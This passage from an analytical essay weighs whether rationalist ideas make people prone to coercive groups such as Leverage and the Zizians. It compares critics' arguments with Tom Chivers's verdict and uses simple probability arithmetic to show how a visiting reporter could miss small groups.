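Read starts with LessWrong's own description of the people who would enjoy the site. They are curious, want to improve themselves, change their minds when they hear a good argument and aren't afraid of weird conclusions. Read thinks each of these qualities is good, but that together they describe someone who feels inadequate, wants friends and can be talked into anything by a clever enough speaker. In his view, most people protect themselves by saying "that sounds nuts" and going home, but a good rationalist feels obliged to find the flaw in the argument first. He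 says that in practice the movement feels "a little less STEM and a lot more New Age", and he compares it to Scientology and the Manson Family.

Chivers saw the same openness and counted it in the rationalists' favour, because they were happy to hear his objections. He and Read can both be right, since someone who will listen to a sceptical journalist will also listen to Brent Dill. Openness protects you from a bad leader if critics can reach you, but it makes you easier to persuade if you only hear from people who agree with him.

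Brennan's article came out about half a year after Read's and works as a partial reply. Brennan accepts that the groups grow out of things rationalists value, but points out that the same habits helped rationalists be right early about COVID-19 and the danger from AI. One of Brennan's interviewees suggested that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Abuse and even murder happen everywhere, but a murder gets more attention when there is a theory of decision-making behind it.

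Leslie is somewhere between the two. He thinks it is "not accidental" that some splinter groups became cults, but calls rationalism "mostly, well, rational". A reader of Read's newsletter suggested another cause, that many Zizians were transgender women who had lost the support of their families. If that is the main reason, the rationalists may have given the group its vocabulary more than they caused its problems.

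Read's argument explains why a rationalist might be easier to recruit, but not how often recruitment happens. Suppose one person in 10,000 would ordinarily join a coercive group, and reading LessWrong raises that to one in 1,000. Read would be right that the site makes people more likely to join, in this case ten times more likely, but 999 out of 1,000 readers still wouldn't join.

### What a reporter could have found in 2017

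Leverage was the easiest of these groups to find. It was still running in the next city while Chivers was in Berkeley, and it already had a poor reputation. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, a LessWrong post, says that people in nearby circles knew basic facts about the organisation, which weren't particularly secret, but that nobody had collected them publicly in one place. A reporter who asked a few people at a party which group to avoid would probably have heard its name. The talk of demons inside Leverage would have been harder to uncover, since its research groups kept secrets even from each other.

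A reporter who asked for the names of people who had recently left MIRI might have found Taylor, who left in 2017, though it is less certain that she would have talked. She wrote about her time there only about four years later, after someone else's essay prompted her to.

Dill's case is harder to judge. The two accusations became known in 2018, when Chivers had finished most of his reporting, but there had been earlier claims against Dill. Someone at CFAR could have answered if asked whether anyone had ever complained to them about a volunteer, although an organisation that thought well of Dill might not have considered the complaints worth mentioning. The women who spoke to Bloomberg feared retribution, so they would have been very unlikely to tell a visitor introduced by the community's leading figures.

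No reporter could have found the Zizians' violence, because it hadn't happened yet. In 2017 LaSota was a newcomer who, according to Leslie, wore a black cape and said her religion was Sith, after the villains in Star Wars. Even if Chivers met her then, it would be unfair to expect him to have predicted a shootout.

### Thirty people and a 2% risk

A little arithmetic shows how easy it would be to miss a small coercive group. Suppose that 2% of members were in one, and that a visitor met 30 members at random. (Both numbers are invented, and Chivers never said how many people he met.) Each person has a 98% chance of not being in such a group, so the chance that none of them is in one is 0.98 multiplied by itself 30 times:

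0.98^30 ≈ 0.55

So a careful visitor would probably miss them. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one, he would need to meet about 150 people.

Chivers didn't meet people at random. If well-placed hosts make the introductions, perhaps only 0.5% of the people he meets are in a coercive group, and the chance of meeting none rises to 86%. If only a third of those members would tell a reporter about their group, the chance that he hears of none is about 95%. Members are also hard to meet. Brennan's interviewees said the main sign that someone had become a Zizian was that they vanished from the internet for a few months.

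Suppose that before such a visit you think it equally likely that there are no coercive groups and that 2% of members are in one. If the visitor meets 30 random people who would all be frank, and none of them mentions a coercive group, you should now be about 65% confident that there are none. If instead his hosts introduce him to people and most victims would keep quiet, you should be only 51% confident.

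The same calculation supports Chivers much more strongly if the question is about the whole community. If 30% of members lived under someone's control, and a third of them would let a visitor know, he would have only about a 4% chance of meeting 30 random members and hearing nothing about it. That chance would be higher if his hosts chose whom he met, but they would have to be very selective to hide such a common problem.

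### Comparing rationalists with other people

To show that the rationalists produce coercive groups unusually often, someone would have to count such groups in similar communities too. The comparison could be with students in strict churches, or with people at meditation centres and start-ups in the Bay Area, as long as they were about as young, as far from home and as likely to live with their colleagues as the rationalists. The researcher would need to define a coercive group before starting, look equally hard in each community, and divide the number of groups found by the number of members and the number of years.

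It is hard to examine other communities as closely as the rationalists, who write long posts about what happens to them. Suppose they and another community of the same size each had ten coercive groups, and outsiders heard about six of the rationalists' groups and one of the other community's. The rationalists would look six times worse, even though both communities had the same number of groups. Six is also too few to estimate a rate precisely. If such groups appear at random at a steady rate, a count of six could easily come from a long-run average anywhere from about two to thirteen.

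Comparing rationalists in different places would also help. If the ideas are to blame, coercive groups should appear wherever people read the Sequences and meet up, including in London. If the causes are high rents, shared houses and jobs that come through friends, the groups should be concentrated around Berkeley. Leverage, Dill and LaSota all had ties to the Bay Area, but so does most of the community.

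Brennan, Read and Leslie don't make such a comparison. If anything, their examples suggest that California has long had such groups. Brennan lists Esalen, a retreat centre, among the Bay Area groups similarly obsessed with psychology. Leslie tells the story of Jack Parsons, a rocketry pioneer in Pasadena who belonged to a polyamorous occult group in the 1940s. Cade Metz told Davis that he could "recognize what someone is going to do based on their proximity to that ideology". This would be strong evidence if Metz had written down his predictions beforehand and they had come true, but Davis didn't ask him what he was predicting.

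### Whether anyone has changed the verdict

The paperback of Chivers's book went on sale in January 2021, nine months before Curzi published her essay, so it couldn't have covered her account or Taylor's. When Chivers talked to Spencer Greenberg in 2022, he was as fond of the rationalists as ever and didn't withdraw the verdict. That conversation came before the Bloomberg investigation and before the Vermont shootout made the Zizians national news. It isn't clear whether he has changed his mind since.

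Barrat, Silver and Ough have no verdict to revise. Silver's book came out a year after the Bloomberg investigation and Ough's in 2025, so both could have discussed at least some of this, but neither seems to have.
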